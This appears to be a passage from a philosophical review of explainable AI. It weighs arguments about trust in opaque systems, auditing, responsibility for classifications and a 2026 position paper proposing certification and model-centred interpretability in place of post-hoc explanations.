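Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations are essential even here. Developers may find them useful for fixing faults, but a patient should care only about how well the finished system performs. An opaque system that has succeeded on many varied cases deserves more trust than an explainable one tested on a few. That is right, but explanations can still help when two systems have equally good test results. An auditor who found that one of them was detecting snow would have a good reason to prefer the other.

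Koskinen (2023) raises a more basic objection in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*. Scientists constantly use results they can't check themselves, and on a widely accepted view this requires trust between people who can take responsibility for their work. Koskinen argues that nobody can take the appropriate responsibility for an opaque system's processing, because nobody can explain the criteria behind its individual classifications. Peters (2024) replies in *Living with Uncertainty* that people can take responsibility for opaque systems, and that Koskinen overlooks how opaque human thinking is.

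An auditor can at least take responsibility for a narrower claim, for example that a particular version of the system passed certain tests on certain kinds of cases. That may be enough for a hospital choosing a system, but it can't settle a patient's complaint about a particular diagnosis.

Relying on auditors is also justified only if they are competent, are free to publish bad results, and have examined the version that people are using. Babic and colleagues warn that institutions can abuse trust and that their credibility may be exaggerated. An audit goes out of date when the developer changes the system or the bank starts lending to different people.

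### Proposals to replace explainable AI

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) is the most sweeping recent criticism of explanations for users. In this position paper, 49 researchers argue that the field should stop trying to win users' trust with post-hoc explanations of opaque models. They criticise DARPA's original programme and the work that followed it. They don't object to models simple enough to understand directly, and they accept that explanation methods can help developers find faults.

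Part of their case concerns post-hoc explanations, many of which come from a second, simpler model. If that model were completely faithful to the original, the original would no longer be a black box and would not need a separate explanation. The second model must therefore be unfaithful, or nobody knows how faithful it is. This is a fair criticism of simplified copies that people treat as complete accounts, but it doesn't apply to counterfactual explanations, which aren't copies of the model.

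Afroogh and colleagues propose four replacements:

- **Interactive AI** would have qualified experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify it under protocols agreed by the scientific community.
- **AI epistemology** would develop rigorous scientific foundations for the field.
- **User-sensible AI** would adapt systems to particular groups of users and their circumstances, with experts as intermediaries.
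- **Model-centred interpretability** would study what a model actually computes, without presenting the results as explanations of the real world.

The first proposal is close to Durán and Pozzi's view, with experts responsible for establishing the record. Afroogh and colleagues define reliance as practical dependence based on consistent performance and verifiable outputs, whether or not the person understands the system. The proposal fits the evidence that explanations seldom help users make better decisions, and it doesn't require a doctor or loan officer to audit the system between cases.

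Certification would do less for the people a system makes decisions about. A certificate might show that a bank's model is right about 95% of applicants, but someone it has refused needs to know whether they are among the other 5%. They would still need the reasons for their refusal to find that out, and a person at the bank with the authority to change the decision if it was wrong.
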